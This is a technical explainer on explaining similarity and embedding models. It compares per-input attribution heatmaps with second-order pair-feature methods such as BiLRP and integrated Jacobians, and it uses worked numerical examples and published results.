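# Why per-input heatmaps fall short for similarity and embedding models

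## Similarity models and the heatmaps drawn for them

A similarity model takes two inputs, such as two photographs or two sentences, and returns a number measuring how alike they are. If the model uses a neural network, it works in two stages. First, a network called the *encoder*, written $\phi$, turns each input into a fixed-length vector called its *embedding*, so inputs $x$ and $x'$ have embeddings $\phi(x)$ and $\phi(x')$. Then a short formula compares the two embeddings. Usually both inputs go through the same encoder with the same weights, an arrangement called a *Siamese network*.

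Face verification is a standard use of similarity models. A border gate compares the embedding of a new photograph with that of a stored one and opens if the two are close enough. In image retrieval, a search engine embeds a query picture and ranks a database by similarity to it. Stylianou, Souvenir and Pless (2019), in *Visualizing Deep Similarity Networks*, studied networks that match landmarks, faces and hotel rooms. Text search works on the same principle. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, explain that people want more than a similarity score because a high score may come from shared meaning or merely from shared words, and the score alone does not show which.

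*Metric learning* trains an encoder to give related inputs nearby embeddings and unrelated inputs distant ones. Contrastive training works on pairs, moving the embeddings of related inputs together and those of unrelated inputs apart. Triplet training works on an anchor, a related input and an unrelated one, and penalises the encoder unless the anchor is closer to the related input than to the unrelated one by a set margin. *FaceNet* (2015), a face-recognition paper, argues for triplets because a loss on pairs pushes all photographs of one person towards a single point, whereas the triplet loss only requires a gap between people. In both methods, the labels apply to whole inputs and don't mark which part of one photograph corresponds to which part of another, so any correspondence between parts is a by-product of training.

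Three formulas for the comparison recur. The *dot product* multiplies the embeddings coordinate by coordinate and adds up:

$$\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x') = \sum_m \phi_m(x)\,\phi_m(x')$$

*Cosine similarity* divides the dot product by the lengths of both embeddings, so the score depends only on their directions and lies between −1 and 1. *Squared distance*, $\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|^2$, is lower for more similar embeddings and zero for identical ones.

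The embeddings (3, 4) and (6, 8) point in the same direction but have lengths 5 and 10. Their dot product is 50, and their cosine similarity is 1, the maximum, even though their squared distance is 25 rather than 0. If every embedding has length one, cosine similarity and squared distance rank all pairs the same way, because squared distance then equals 2 minus twice the cosine. The choice of measure varies in practice. *Octuplet Loss* (2022), another face-recognition paper, sets up triplet training with cosine, Euclidean and squared Euclidean distance.

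### How a classifier's heatmap comes about

Researchers first developed heatmaps for classifiers, which take one input and return a score for each class. The score for a given class is a function $f(x)$ of the input. A heatmap gives each feature of the input, such as a pixel or a word, a number for its share of that score and shows the numbers as colours. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define the output of all such methods as a vector with one entry per input feature.

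*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) draws its heatmap from the gradient, which is the set of derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels. The paper starts from a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of pixels, so the size of a pixel's weight gives its importance. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it close to a given image, and the derivatives are the weights of that function. The map shows their absolute values, so a bright pixel is one where a small change would alter the score a lot.

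**Gradient × input** multiplies each feature by the derivative of the score with respect to that feature and keeps the sign. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses two investments to show how sensitivity, which the gradient measures, differs from contribution. The investments grow to a final capital of $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradient is 1.05 for the first and 10 for the second, so the next dollar should go into the second. But if the investor put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first contributes 105,000 dollars to the final capital and the second contributes 10,000. Gradient × input computes these contributions.

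**Integrated gradients.** Both methods fail where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable network that rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays flat from there on. At $x=2$ the derivative is zero, so the input gets no credit for a score that it plainly produced. Their remedy is a *reference input* $r$, a neutral input such as a black image or a zero word embedding. The method walks in a straight line from $r$ to $x$ and averages the derivative along the way:

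$$(x_i - r_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(r+\alpha(x-r)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so it averages one half. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives the full credit of 1. In general, the entries sum to $f(x)-f(r)$, a property called completeness. The drawback is computing time, since the method needs 20 to 300 passes through the network, according to Sundararajan and colleagues.

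**Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)** starts with the score at the output and passes it back layer by layer. Each neuron divides its share among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed (its activation times the connecting weight). If a neuron with a share of 8 received 3 units from one neighbour and 1 from another, they get 6 and 2. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on these methods, names conservation as the governing principle, meaning that the total stays the same from layer to layer, apart from what bias terms and a small stabilising constant absorb. Ancona and colleagues proved that LRP's basic rule gives the same map as gradient × input whenever the network's only nonlinearity is the rectifier (ReLU), which sets negative values to zero. Other LRP rules, which favour positive contributions, break that equality on purpose to get less noisy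 maps.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the network's last convolutional layer. That layer holds a stack of coarse grids, called channels, each of which records where in the image a learned pattern occurs. For each channel, Grad-CAM computes the derivative of the score with respect to every cell and averages these derivatives to get the channel's weight. It then adds up the weighted channels, sets negative values to zero and stretches the result to the size of the image. The grid may be only 14 cells wide, so fine detail is lost. But according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), such layers tend to carry more information about the class than raw pixel gradients, which are noisy.

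The five methods can disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations was below 0.5. They conclude that every method makes assumptions, and that a heatmap is meaningful only together with the choices used to produce it, including the reference. The methods share a format, one number per feature of one input.

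### Holding one input fixed

None of these recipes requires $f$ to be a class score. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that Grad-CAM accepts any differentiable output, such as a word in a caption. A similarity score is differentiable too, but it has two inputs and the recipes take only one, so we hold $x'$ fixed and treat the score as a function of $x$ alone.

*GAM* (Barkan, Caciularu and colleagues, 2021) shows that the step from classifier heatmaps to similarity heatmaps is small. In the last layer of an ordinary classifier, the score for class $j$ is the dot product of the image's embedding with a weight vector $w_j$, plus a constant. In a similarity model with a dot-product score, the score is the dot product of the image's embedding with $\phi(x')$, the embedding of the second image. While $x'$ stays fixed, $\phi(x')$ is a constant vector that plays the same role as $w_j$. The heatmap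 for the first image therefore shows the evidence that it belongs to a class defined by the second.

All five methods now run unchanged. For the gradient, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\,\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x') = \sum_m \phi_m(x')\,\frac{\partial \phi_m(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

and a further factor $x_i$ turns this into gradient × input. Integrated gradients moves $x$ along its path from the reference input while $x'$ stays where it is. LRP splits the score over the coordinates of the embedding and sends the shares back through the branch of the network that processed $x$. Grad-CAM weights the channels of $x$ by the derivatives of the similarity.

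A second run with the roles swapped produces the map for $x'$. In *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning*, Hamilton, Lundberg and colleagues (2021) use the same swap for methods that need no derivatives. They replace parts of the retrieved image with background, keep the query unchanged, and record how the score changes. They then switch the two inputs to explain the query.

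For some networks the fixed-partner map even follows from plain algebra. Many image encoders end in average pooling: the embedding is the mean of the local vectors at each cell of the last grid. Stylianou and colleagues substitute that mean into the cosine formula for one image and leave the other image's embedding whole. The score falls apart into one term per cell,

$$\text{cosine similarity} = \sum_{p} \frac{a_p\cdot\phi(x')}{K^2\,\|\phi(x)\|\,\|\phi(x')\|}$$

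where $a_p$ is the local vector at cell $p$ and the grid has $K$ by $K$ cells. Coloured in, the terms form a heatmap that sums exactly to the similarity. The same substitution on the other side gives the other map. For two photographs of rooms in different hotels, the pair of maps lights up similar lamps mounted on the headboards, a resemblance that a person comparing the rooms might well have missed.

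*Why do These Match?* (2019), a study of fashion and animal images, compared heatmaps made by altering one image while keeping its partner fixed with heatmaps made by altering both. Altering both images multiplies the number of runs and can mislead. Suppose two garments count as similar if both have a certain button or both lack it. Covering the button in one photograph lowers the score, but covering it in both leaves the score high, so the button looks irrelevant. The maps made with a fixed partner generally did better in the study's tests, which added or deleted pixels in order of their importance on the map.

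A similarity score requires two inputs, so an embedding network given a single image at inference has no score to differentiate. *Adapting Grad-CAM for Embedding Networks* (2020) addresses this by storing Grad-CAM weights during training and looking up suitable ones later. This workaround is unnecessary when a pair is available, and *Towards Visually Explaining Similarity Models* (2020) presents a way to derive attention maps from, in principle, any measure of distance between feature vectors.

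Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020) write in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* that classifier methods cannot be directly applied to similarity models, because these methods often assume local linearity, while a dot product is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each embedding when the other is fixed. This is true of the joint score, but the methods can still be run on one side at a time, since fixing $x'$ gives them the single-input function they require. The objection applies to what the resulting maps leave out.

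Replacing $x'$ with a different photograph generally changes the map for $x$, because $\phi(x')$ enters every term. But $\phi(x')$ compresses all of $x'$ into a single vector, and no entry in the map for $x$ refers to a particular region of $x'$. With 100 features on each side, the two runs yield 100 numbers for each input. A pair matrix, with a score for each feature of one input combined with each feature of the other, would have 10,000 entries. In the hotel photographs, a viewer easily connects lamp to lamp because each map has one obvious bright spot and both spots show the same kind of object, but the viewer supplies that connection and neither map contains it.

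### A model that counts digits

The gap is easy to examine in a very small model. The one used here is a simpler variant of a test by Eberle and colleagues, who trained a network to count the matches between two sequences of six digits so that they would know the correct explanation in advance.

Here the inputs are two-digit strings, and the encoder only counts digits. The embedding has ten coordinates, which hold the number of times each digit from 0 to 9 occurs in the string. "37" becomes a vector with a 1 in the coordinate for 3, a 1 in the coordinate for 7 and zeros elsewhere. The encoder ignores order, so "73" has the same embedding. Older text-search systems similarly compared documents by their word counts. Opitz and colleagues describe this "bag of words" approach as transparent but weak, because it cannot match paraphrases.

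The score is the dot product. "37" against "48" scores 0, and "37" against "35" scores 1, for the shared 3. "37" against "37" scores 2, which is 1 × 1 for the 3 plus 1 × 1 for the 7. "37" against "73" also scores 2, by the same sum.

The features to colour are the first and second digits of each string. The heatmaps for the left and right strings each put one number on each digit. Suppose someone has the score of 2 and both heatmaps but cannot see the strings, and must work out which digit on the left matched which digit on the right.

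## The case for explaining similarity by pairs of features

The heatmaps do not contain the answer. When the model compares "37" with "37", both digits on the left get a 1, because each has one copy on the right, and the digits on the right get a 1 for the same reason. When it compares "37" with "73", all four digits get a 1 again. A pair matrix, with a row for each digit on the left and a column for each digit on the right, separates the two cases:

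$$\text{37 and 37: }\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{37 and 73: }\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Two groups, one in Berlin and one in Stuttgart, have built most of the case that this failure is general. Eberle and colleagues in Berlin base their argument on the dot product being bilinear. Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, attribute the problem to the number of inputs, since a similarity model takes two and integrated gradients handles only one. Vasileiou and Eberle (2024), in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, consider interactions between features the right level of detail for explaining why two texts scored high or low. Opitz and colleagues make the strongest claim in their survey, which holds that a similarity model's predictions do not depend on individual features, because the model multiplies the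 two embeddings. They conclude that "first-order methods", which give one score per feature, "do not suffice"; second-order methods give one score per pair of features. Möller is one of the survey's four authors, so its conclusion is not independent evidence.

A lamp in a hotel photograph contributes to a similarity score only in combination with what the second photograph shows. If the second photograph had an embedding of zero, the score would be zero whatever the first one showed, and the lamp would contribute nothing. The floor area of a room works the same way. The 20 square metres of a 5-by-4-metre room cannot be divided into a share from the length and a share from the width. But if we split the length into 2 and 3 metres, and the width into 1 and 3 metres, the floor divides exactly into four rectangles of 2, 6, 3 and 9 square metres, each belonging to one stretch of length and one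 stretch of width.

### The linear case

Suppose the encoder only multiplies the input by a fixed matrix, so that $\phi(x)=Wx$. The matrix has one column for each input feature. Column $i$, written $W_i$, is the embedding that one unit of feature $i$ would produce alone, and the embedding of the whole input is the sum of these columns, each weighted by the amount of its feature: $\phi(x)=\sum_i x_i W_i$. Putting this sum in for both inputs and multiplying out gives

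$$y(x,x') = Wx\cdot Wx' = \sum_{i}\sum_{i'} (W_i\cdot W_{i'})\,x_i\,x'_{i'}$$

where $y$ is the similarity score, $i$ runs over the features of $x$ and $i'$ over the features of $x'$. Every term contains one feature from each input. Eberle and colleagues take the terms as the entries of the pair matrix.

As a worked case, take a text model that counts three words and maps the counts to an embedding with two coordinates. Let the columns be (2, 0) for "car", (1, 1) for "truck" and (−1, 2) for "boat". The first text contains "car" and "truck" once each. The second contains "truck" twice and "boat" once. Their embeddings are (3, 1) and (1, 4), so the score is 3 + 4 = 7. For the pair matrix, we need the dot products between columns, which are 2 for car and truck, −2 for car and boat, 2 for truck and truck, and 1 for truck and boat. Multiplying each by the two word counts gives:

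| First text | truck (twice) | boat (once) |
|---|---|---|
| car (once) | 4 | −2 |
| truck (once) | 4 | 1 |

The entries sum to 7. Pairing "car" with "truck" adds as much as pairing "truck" with "truck", but a list of shared words would miss the first pair. Pairing "car" with "boat" lowers the score. An entry is large only if both words occur and their columns point in similar directions. The calculation is exact because it only rearranges the score.

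The digit counter is also a linear encoder. Each position in the string has ten features, one for each possible digit, and a given digit has the same column in every position. The dot product of two columns is therefore 1 if their digits are equal and 0 if they differ, regardless of position, which gives the two matrices above.

### From a linear encoder to a deep one

A deep encoder has no fixed columns, but Eberle and colleagues arrive at a similar formula through a Taylor expansion. A Taylor expansion reconstructs a function around a reference point from its value, its slopes and its curvatures there. With reference inputs $r$ and $r'$ it reads

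$$y(x,x') = y(r,r') + \sum_i \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}(x_i-r_i) + \sum_{i'} \frac{\partial y}{\partial x'_{i'}}(x'_{i'}-r'_{i'}) + \sum_{i,i'} \frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial x_i\,\partial x'_{i'}}(x_i-r_i)(x'_{i'}-r'_{i'}) + \dots$$

with all derivatives taken at the reference. The two single sums hold terms that a per-input map could display, one feature at a time. The double sum holds the pairs. The dots stand for terms with two features of the same input and for terms of higher order.

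How the score divides among these groups depends on the reference and the encoder. Eberle and colleagues assume that the encoder is positively homogeneous, meaning that $\phi(tx)=t\,\phi(x)$ for every positive factor $t$. Doubling every pixel value, for example, doubles every coordinate of the embedding. Networks made of convolutions, rectifiers and max-pooling have this property if they have no bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its weighted sums. Eberle and colleagues use the two inputs scaled almost to zero as the reference, $r=\varepsilon x$ and $r'=\varepsilon x'$, with $\varepsilon$ close to zero.

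At that reference, the constant term disappears. Both embeddings shrink by the factor $\varepsilon$, so their dot product is $\varepsilon^2$ times the original score.

For the single-feature terms, the slope with respect to $x_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i} = \sum_m \phi_m(\varepsilon x')\,\frac{\partial \phi_m(\varepsilon x)}{\partial x_i}$$

This is the gradient behind the fixed-partner heatmap, but with the partner faded. The partner's embedding $\phi(\varepsilon x')$ equals $\varepsilon\,\phi(x')$ and goes to zero. The derivatives of $\phi$ stay the same, because fading scales changes in the input and the embedding by the same factor. The slope therefore goes to zero, and by the same reasoning so does the slope for each feature of $x'$.

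The pair terms behave differently. Differentiating once with respect to each input leaves

$$\frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial x_i\,\partial x'_{i'}} = \sum_m \frac{\partial \phi_m}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial \phi_m}{\partial x'_{i'}}$$

which contains derivatives of the encoder but no embedding. Fading does not affect it. The terms behind the dots all differentiate the encoder at least twice with respect to the same input, and they vanish if the encoder is also piecewise linear, as a rectifier network is. Eberle and colleagues add that condition in the journal version of their paper. Only the pairs remain:

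$$y(x,x') = \sum_{i,i'} x_i\,x'_{i'}\,\frac{\partial^2 y(x,x')}{\partial x_i\,\partial x'_{i'}}$$

The *Hessian × Product* method, named after the Hessian (the table of a function's second derivatives), scores pairs of features. A pair gets a high score if both features are present in the data and the model responds to them jointly.

This derivation is the strongest argument for pairs because it starts from an expansion that allows single-feature terms, and those terms turn out to be zero. However, the result depends on using a reference whose embedding is close to zero. With a nonzero reference embedding, single-feature terms can reappear in the similarity score. Similarly, a room that grows from 1 by 1 metre to 5 by 4 metres gains 4 square metres from the added length alone, 3 from the added width alone and 12 from the two together.

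### A pair matrix made of ordinary heatmaps

The sum over $m$ in the second derivative leads to a recipe that needs no second derivatives. Treat coordinate $m$ of the embedding as if it were a class score, and compute its gradient × input map, written $\mathrm{GI}(\phi_m,x)$, for each of the two inputs. Form the *outer product* of the two maps, a table that multiplies every entry of one map by every entry of the other. Repeat this for all $h$ coordinates and add up the tables:

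$$\text{Hessian × Product} = \sum_{m=1}^{h} \mathrm{GI}(\phi_m,x)\otimes \mathrm{GI}(\phi_m,x')$$

A two-feature encoder with one rectifier shows what happens. Let its coordinates be $\phi_1(x)=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2)$ and $\phi_2(x)=x_1+x_2$, and compare $x=(3,1)$ with $x'=(2,1)$. The embeddings are (2, 4) and (1, 3), and the score is 14. For the first coordinate the gradient × input maps are (3, −1) and (2, −1), and for the second they are (3, 1) and (2, 1). The outer products add up to

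$$\begin{pmatrix}6&-3\\-2&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}6&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}12&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Each coordinate on its own connects every feature with every other. In the sum the crosswise connections cancel, so feature 1 matches only feature 1 and feature 2 only feature 2. Now replace $x'$ with (1, 2). The rectifier sets the first coordinate of its embedding to zero, the first table empties, and the second alone gives

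$$\begin{pmatrix}3&6\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

with a score of 12. The largest entry now connects feature 1 of $x$ with feature 2 of $x'$. In a linear encoder the strength of a connection, $W_i\cdot W_{i'}$, is the same for all inputs, whereas here it changes with them.

The entries sum to the score in both cases because of Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions. The gradient × input map of coordinate $m$ sums to $\phi_m(x)$, so table $m$ sums to $\phi_m(x)\,\phi_m(x')$, and all the tables together sum to the dot product.

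The formula builds a pair matrix from $2h$ ordinary single-input heatmaps, so classifier methods are adequate building blocks. They fall short when applied to the finished score, in which the $h$ coordinates have already merged. The explanation also needs all $h$ coordinates, whereas earlier work displayed only the ten that added most to a similarity. Stylianou and colleagues tested 1,000 pairs of face photographs, each pair showing the same person, and found that the top ten of 512 coordinates made up less than 30% of the score on average.

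### Integrated Jacobians and BiLRP

Hessian × Product inherits the weaknesses of gradient × input. It gives no credit where the encoder has levelled off, and many encoders are not positively homogeneous. Möller and colleagues derive pair scores for any differentiable Siamese encoder by extending integrated gradients. They start from a difference of differences:

$$y(x,x')-y(r,x')-y(x,r')+y(r,r') = \big(\phi(x)-\phi(r)\big)\cdot\big(\phi(x')-\phi(r')\big)$$

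The left side starts with the score and subtracts the score each input would get with a neutral input. It then adds back the score of the two neutral inputs, because the subtraction removed it twice. The result is the interaction, the part of the score that depends on both inputs together. For a dot product, multiplying out the brackets on the right side gives the same quantity.

Each bracket on the right is the change in an embedding between the reference and the input. Integrated gradients can divide that change among the features, one coordinate at a time. The average derivatives along the path form a table,

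$$J_{mi} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \phi_m\big(r+\alpha(x-r)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

which Möller and colleagues call an *integrated Jacobian*, since a Jacobian is the table of first derivatives of a function with several outputs. With $J'$ for the corresponding table of $x'$, the score for a pair of features is

$$A_{ii'} = (x_i-r_i)\Big(\sum_m J_{mi}\,J'_{mi'}\Big)(x'_{i'}-r'_{i'})$$

This is again a sum of outer products, but it uses integrated gradients maps where Hessian × Product uses gradient × input maps. If the encoder is positively homogeneous and the reference is all zeros, the derivatives are constant along the path, so the two methods give the same matrix.

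Hessian × Product and the method based on integrated Jacobians give different results on the network that Sundararajan and colleagues used to argue against plain gradients, whose output rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. If this network is used as an encoder with one feature and one embedding coordinate, and both inputs are 2, then both embeddings are 1 and so is the similarity score. Hessian × Product returns 0 because the derivative at 2 is zero. The integrated Jacobian is ½ for each input, so the second method returns 2 × ½ × ½ × 2 = 1, which is the full score.

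The entries of $A$ always sum to the difference of differences. They sum to the score only if every pair that includes a reference input scores zero. Möller and colleagues meet this condition by shifting the embeddings and fine-tuning the model. For text, they add up the entries for each pair of tokens (words or pieces of words), which gives a table with one sentence's tokens as rows and the other's as columns. In one of their examples, with a similarity of 0.82, the table connects "coffee" with "coffee" and "not … good" with "bad".

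Such tables are rarely as easy to read as that one. Across 1,000 sentence pairs, the strongest 5% of feature-pair scores added up to 77% of the similarity on average, but the standard deviation was 133 percentage points. Möller and colleagues had to include at least 78% of the feature pairs to bring it below 5 points. Someone who looks only at the brightest cells can therefore badly misjudge an individual comparison.

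Derivatives are also noisy. Eberle and colleagues point to a "shattering" effect, in which the gradient becomes larger, more erratic and less informative with every added layer. Their method, BiLRP, replaces the gradient × input maps with LRP maps. It runs both inputs through the encoder, computes an LRP map for every coordinate of both embeddings, and sums the outer products as before. A parameter $\gamma$ sets how strongly LRP favours positive weights. At $\gamma=0$ BiLRP reduces to Hessian × Product, and small positive values suppress much of the noise. For rectifier networks without bias terms, the entries sum to the score. Vasileiou and Eberle adapted BiLRP to Transformers, the type of network behind current text encoders, where biases leave part of the score unassigned. Other heatmap methods could replace LRP, but the result would no longer be derived from Taylor expansions.

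### What pair scores have brought out

BiLRP produced some matches that a viewer would probably not have guessed. Eberle and colleagues applied it to VGG-16, an image network trained for classification, with the dot product of its last feature layer as the similarity. BiLRP matched the eyes in two pictures of birds and the front parts in two pictures of aeroplanes, but it also matched a horse's muzzle to a sheep's head. In another comparison, the score came from a small white calf at the edge of one photograph, not from the two large animals that one would expect to account for it. Per-input heatmaps might well have highlighted the calf without showing what it matched.

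Pair scores can also show which kinds of words a model matches. Vasileiou and Eberle computed them for 1,379 sentence pairs from a standard similarity benchmark and added them up by part of speech. They were most critical of BERT, a general language model, for which they used the vector of one special token as the sentence embedding. Its largest positive contributions came from pairing nouns with nouns, with verbs, and with the marker that separates sentences, which has no meaning that a noun could share. Of the five models they tested, BERT also agreed least with the benchmark's human similarity ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.20.

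*Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024), also from the Stuttgart group, extends integrated Jacobians to comparisons of images with text. It studies CLIP, a family of models that use one encoder for images and another for captions to place both in one embedding space. The derivation still works with two encoders because it only requires that neither embedding depends on the other input. It would fail for a network that processes both inputs together.

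The result is a score for each pair of image patch and caption token. Moeller and colleagues add up the scores for one phrase to get a heatmap of the image for that phrase alone, whereas a per-input map covers the whole caption. They used this on photographs of two different objects, both named in the caption. The score between a phrase and its own object was positive in 97.1% of cases, and the score between a phrase and the other object was negative in 65.6%. So a mismatch between a phrase and a region often lowers CLIP's similarity score, even when the caption as a whole fits the picture.

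### Matching patches without derivatives

For encoders that end in average pooling, pair scores require no derivatives at all. Stylianou and colleagues split only one embedding into its local vectors. Zhu, Yang and Chen (2019), in *Visual Explanation for Deep Metric Learning*, split both. If one image has $P$ patches with vectors $a_p$ and the other has $P'$ patches with vectors $a'_q$, then

$$\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x') = \Big(\frac{1}{P}\sum_p a_p\Big)\cdot\Big(\frac{1}{P'}\sum_q a'_q\Big) = \frac{1}{PP'}\sum_p\sum_q a_p\cdot a'_q$$

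The similarity is exactly the mean of all patch-to-patch dot products. For example, if one image has the patch vectors (4, 0) and (0, 2), and the other has (3, 1) and (1, 3), their embeddings are the means (2, 1) and (2, 2), with a dot product of 6. The four patch-to-patch products are 12, 4, 2 and 6, and their mean is also 6. Cosine similarity splits the same way, except that each product is divided by the lengths of both embeddings.

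Zhu and colleagues illustrate the benefit of pair scores with two photographs of faces. The per-input map of the first is bright at the eyes and mouth, but the map of the second is bright only at the eyes, so the maps leave it unclear what the first mouth matched. The pair scores for the second mouth are high at the first mouth, which shows that the two matched. The second mouth looked unimportant in its per-input map because its total score over the whole first face was low compared with that of the eyes.

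Max-pooling needs a different calculation because it keeps only the largest value of each channel. Stylianou and colleagues assign that value to the cell where it occurred, divide it equally if there is a tie, and set all other cells to zero. Zhu and colleagues do nearly the same with a mask. After this step is applied to both images, each channel connects one cell in the first image with one cell in the second, so the pair matrix has few nonzero entries. Average pooling spreads the score over all cells, so the regions of similarity in the face networks of Stylianou and colleagues were larger with average pooling than with max-pooling. For one query photograph, the emphasis also shifted from the glasses with average pooling to the shape of the eyebrows with max-pooling.

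Many encoders have a further layer after the last grid, which multiplies each local vector by a matrix $V_p$ and adds a bias vector $b$. The dot product then has four parts:

$$\sum_{p,q}(V_pa_p)\cdot(V_qa'_q)\;+\;\sum_p (V_pa_p)\cdot b\;+\;\sum_q b\cdot(V_qa'_q)\;+\;b\cdot b$$

Each of the two middle sums involves the patches of only one image. A patch whose vector $V_pa_p$ points in the direction of $b$ raises the score whatever the other image shows. Opitz and colleagues claim that predictions do not depend on individual features, which is too strong for encoders of this type. The claim holds for the multiplication of the embeddings, but not always for the features that produced them. The derivation of Hessian × Product excludes biases, so this problem does not arise there. Zhu and colleagues write that one could treat the middle sums as negligible, but observe that these sums affect the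 per-input maps, and compute the maps both with and without them.

Some models compute the similarity score from matched pairs. ColBERT, a text-search model described by Opitz and colleagues, keeps one vector for each token. It matches each query token to the document token with the highest dot product, then sums these maxima to get the similarity. A list of the matched pairs therefore fully accounts for the score at the level of token vectors. For models that compare images with text, Moeller and colleagues mention two methods that also obtain importance values by multiplying pairs of embeddings: the Image-Text Similarity Map and a 2022 method by Black and colleagues.

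All of these shortcuts connect vectors from a late layer, and each late vector contains information from beyond its own position. The last grid of VGG-16 is 32 times coarser than the image, so a photograph 128 pixels square ends up as four cells by four. Every convolution before that grid mixes each cell with its neighbours, so a final vector depends on a much larger area of the image than the square it corresponds to. A Transformer mixes further, because in each layer a token's vector can take in information from all the other tokens. In "the coffee was not good", the late vector for "good" may include the "not", so a strong match between "good" and "bad" would look like a mistake even though the score was sound. Opitz and colleagues warn that alignments of last-layer vectors can mislead readers for this reason.

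Möller and colleagues give an example where the choice of layer changes the explanation. The word "poorly" reverses the meaning of one of their sentences. It lowers the similarity in the pair scores for layers 7 and 11 of the encoder, but this negative contribution is gone at the output layer, presumably because the word's effect has by then spread into the vectors of neighbouring words. Their statistics across 1,000 sentence pairs fit this reading, since 38% of the pair scores were negative at layer 11, while 95% were positive at the output layer.

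BiLRP and integrated Jacobians can in principle trace pairs back to pixels and words, as Eberle and colleagues did for VGG-16, but researchers often stop at an earlier step to save computing time. The CLIP results above connect vectors from the second-to-last layer of each encoder, and Moeller and colleagues acknowledge that these vectors are not strictly tied to the input at their position. Still, the link between vector and position seems to hold fairly well. In OpenAI's original CLIP model, the highest-scoring patch for a named object lay inside the box human annotators had drawn around that object in 79% of cases.

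## The case for one heatmap per input

The question in the digit puzzle is which part of one input matched which part of the other. People who use a search engine often have a simpler question. They already know their query and want to see where in a result the match lies. *X-MIR* (Hu, Vasu and Hoogs, 2022) addresses this question for doctors who search an archive of medical images, and one heatmap on the retrieved image is enough to answer it.

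Researchers still work this way. *CheXtriev* (2026), a system for retrieving chest X-rays, covers one anatomical region of the retrieved X-ray at a time and records how far the X-ray's cosine similarity to the query falls. *InfoCIR* (2026), a tool for searching with a picture and text together, overlays a heatmap on a result after each search to help users improve their prompt. *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions* (2026), on matching images with long descriptions, keeps the text fixed and colours each pixel by the size of the derivative, though only as an illustration.

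A heatmap is also easier to read than a pair table, because it fits over the picture. Most standard image encoders end in a 7 by 7 grid, so a table pairing every cell of one image with every cell of the other has 2,401 entries. Looking at only the largest entries can mislead, as Möller and colleagues found.

### Guarantees from classifier theory

When the query is fixed, similarity is a function of one input. This lets Hamilton and colleagues apply a theory of fair credit that researchers already use for classifiers. Like Opitz and colleagues, they distinguish first-order from second-order explanations, and the theory applies most directly to first-order explanations.

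The theory comes from games in which players earn money as a team and have to divide it. Here the players are parts of the retrieved image, such as patches. The earnings of a group $S$ are the similarity score when only the parts in $S$ are visible:

$$v_1(S) = y\big(x,\ \mathrm{mask}(x',S)\big)$$

The query is $x$ and the result is $x'$. The mask keeps the parts in $S$ and replaces the others with a neutral background, for example a blurred copy of the image. The *Shapley value* of part $i$ is the amount it adds to the score, averaged over every order in which the parts could appear:

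$$c_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big(v_1(S\cup\{i\})-v_1(S)\big)$$

where $N$ is the set of all parts and $|S|$ is the number of parts in $S$.

Suppose a hotel photograph shows two lamps, and the encoder uses max-pooling, so only the stronger lamp counts. The similarity to the query is 4 with only the left lamp visible, 6 with only the right lamp, 6 with both and 0 with neither. If we cover one lamp at a time, the left lamp seems to contribute nothing and the right lamp 2, which leaves 4 of the 6 points unexplained. Shapley values instead average what each lamp adds over the two orders in which the lamps can appear. The left lamp adds 4 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so it gets 2. The right lamp adds 6 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so it gets 4, and the two values sum to the full score of 6.

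Shapley values are the only way of dividing the credit that has four properties:

- The shares add up to the full score minus the score of the bare background.
- A part that never affects the score gets nothing.
- Parts with the same effect get the same share.
- If a score is the sum of two other scores, each part's share is the sum of its shares in those two.

Computing the values exactly takes too long for more than a few parts, because the number of groups doubles with each added part. Kernel SHAP, a method made for classifiers, samples random groups and fits a weighted linear model to their scores. It works on similarity scores once $v_1$ replaces the class score. LIME and Partition SHAP also work with this change. LIME fits a linear model too, but gives more weight to groups that leave the image nearly intact, while Partition SHAP works with nested squares of pixels.

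For a dot product between encoders that end in average pooling, Hamilton and colleagues derive the Shapley values without sampling. If the result has $P'$ patches with vectors $a'_q$, and the background has the vectors $b'_q$, then patch $q$ gets

$$\frac{1}{P'}\,\phi(x)\cdot(a'_q-b'_q)$$

With a background of zeros, this is the map that Stylianou and colleagues derived algebraically, except that they also divided by the lengths of the embeddings. A different background lets us ask a more specific question, such as why one result ranked above another. In one example, the query and the best result both show a person playing a guitar, and the second-best result is a picture of a guitar. The map highlights the guitar when no background is used, but when the second-best result is the background, it highlights the player, whose presence is the reason the best result ranked higher.

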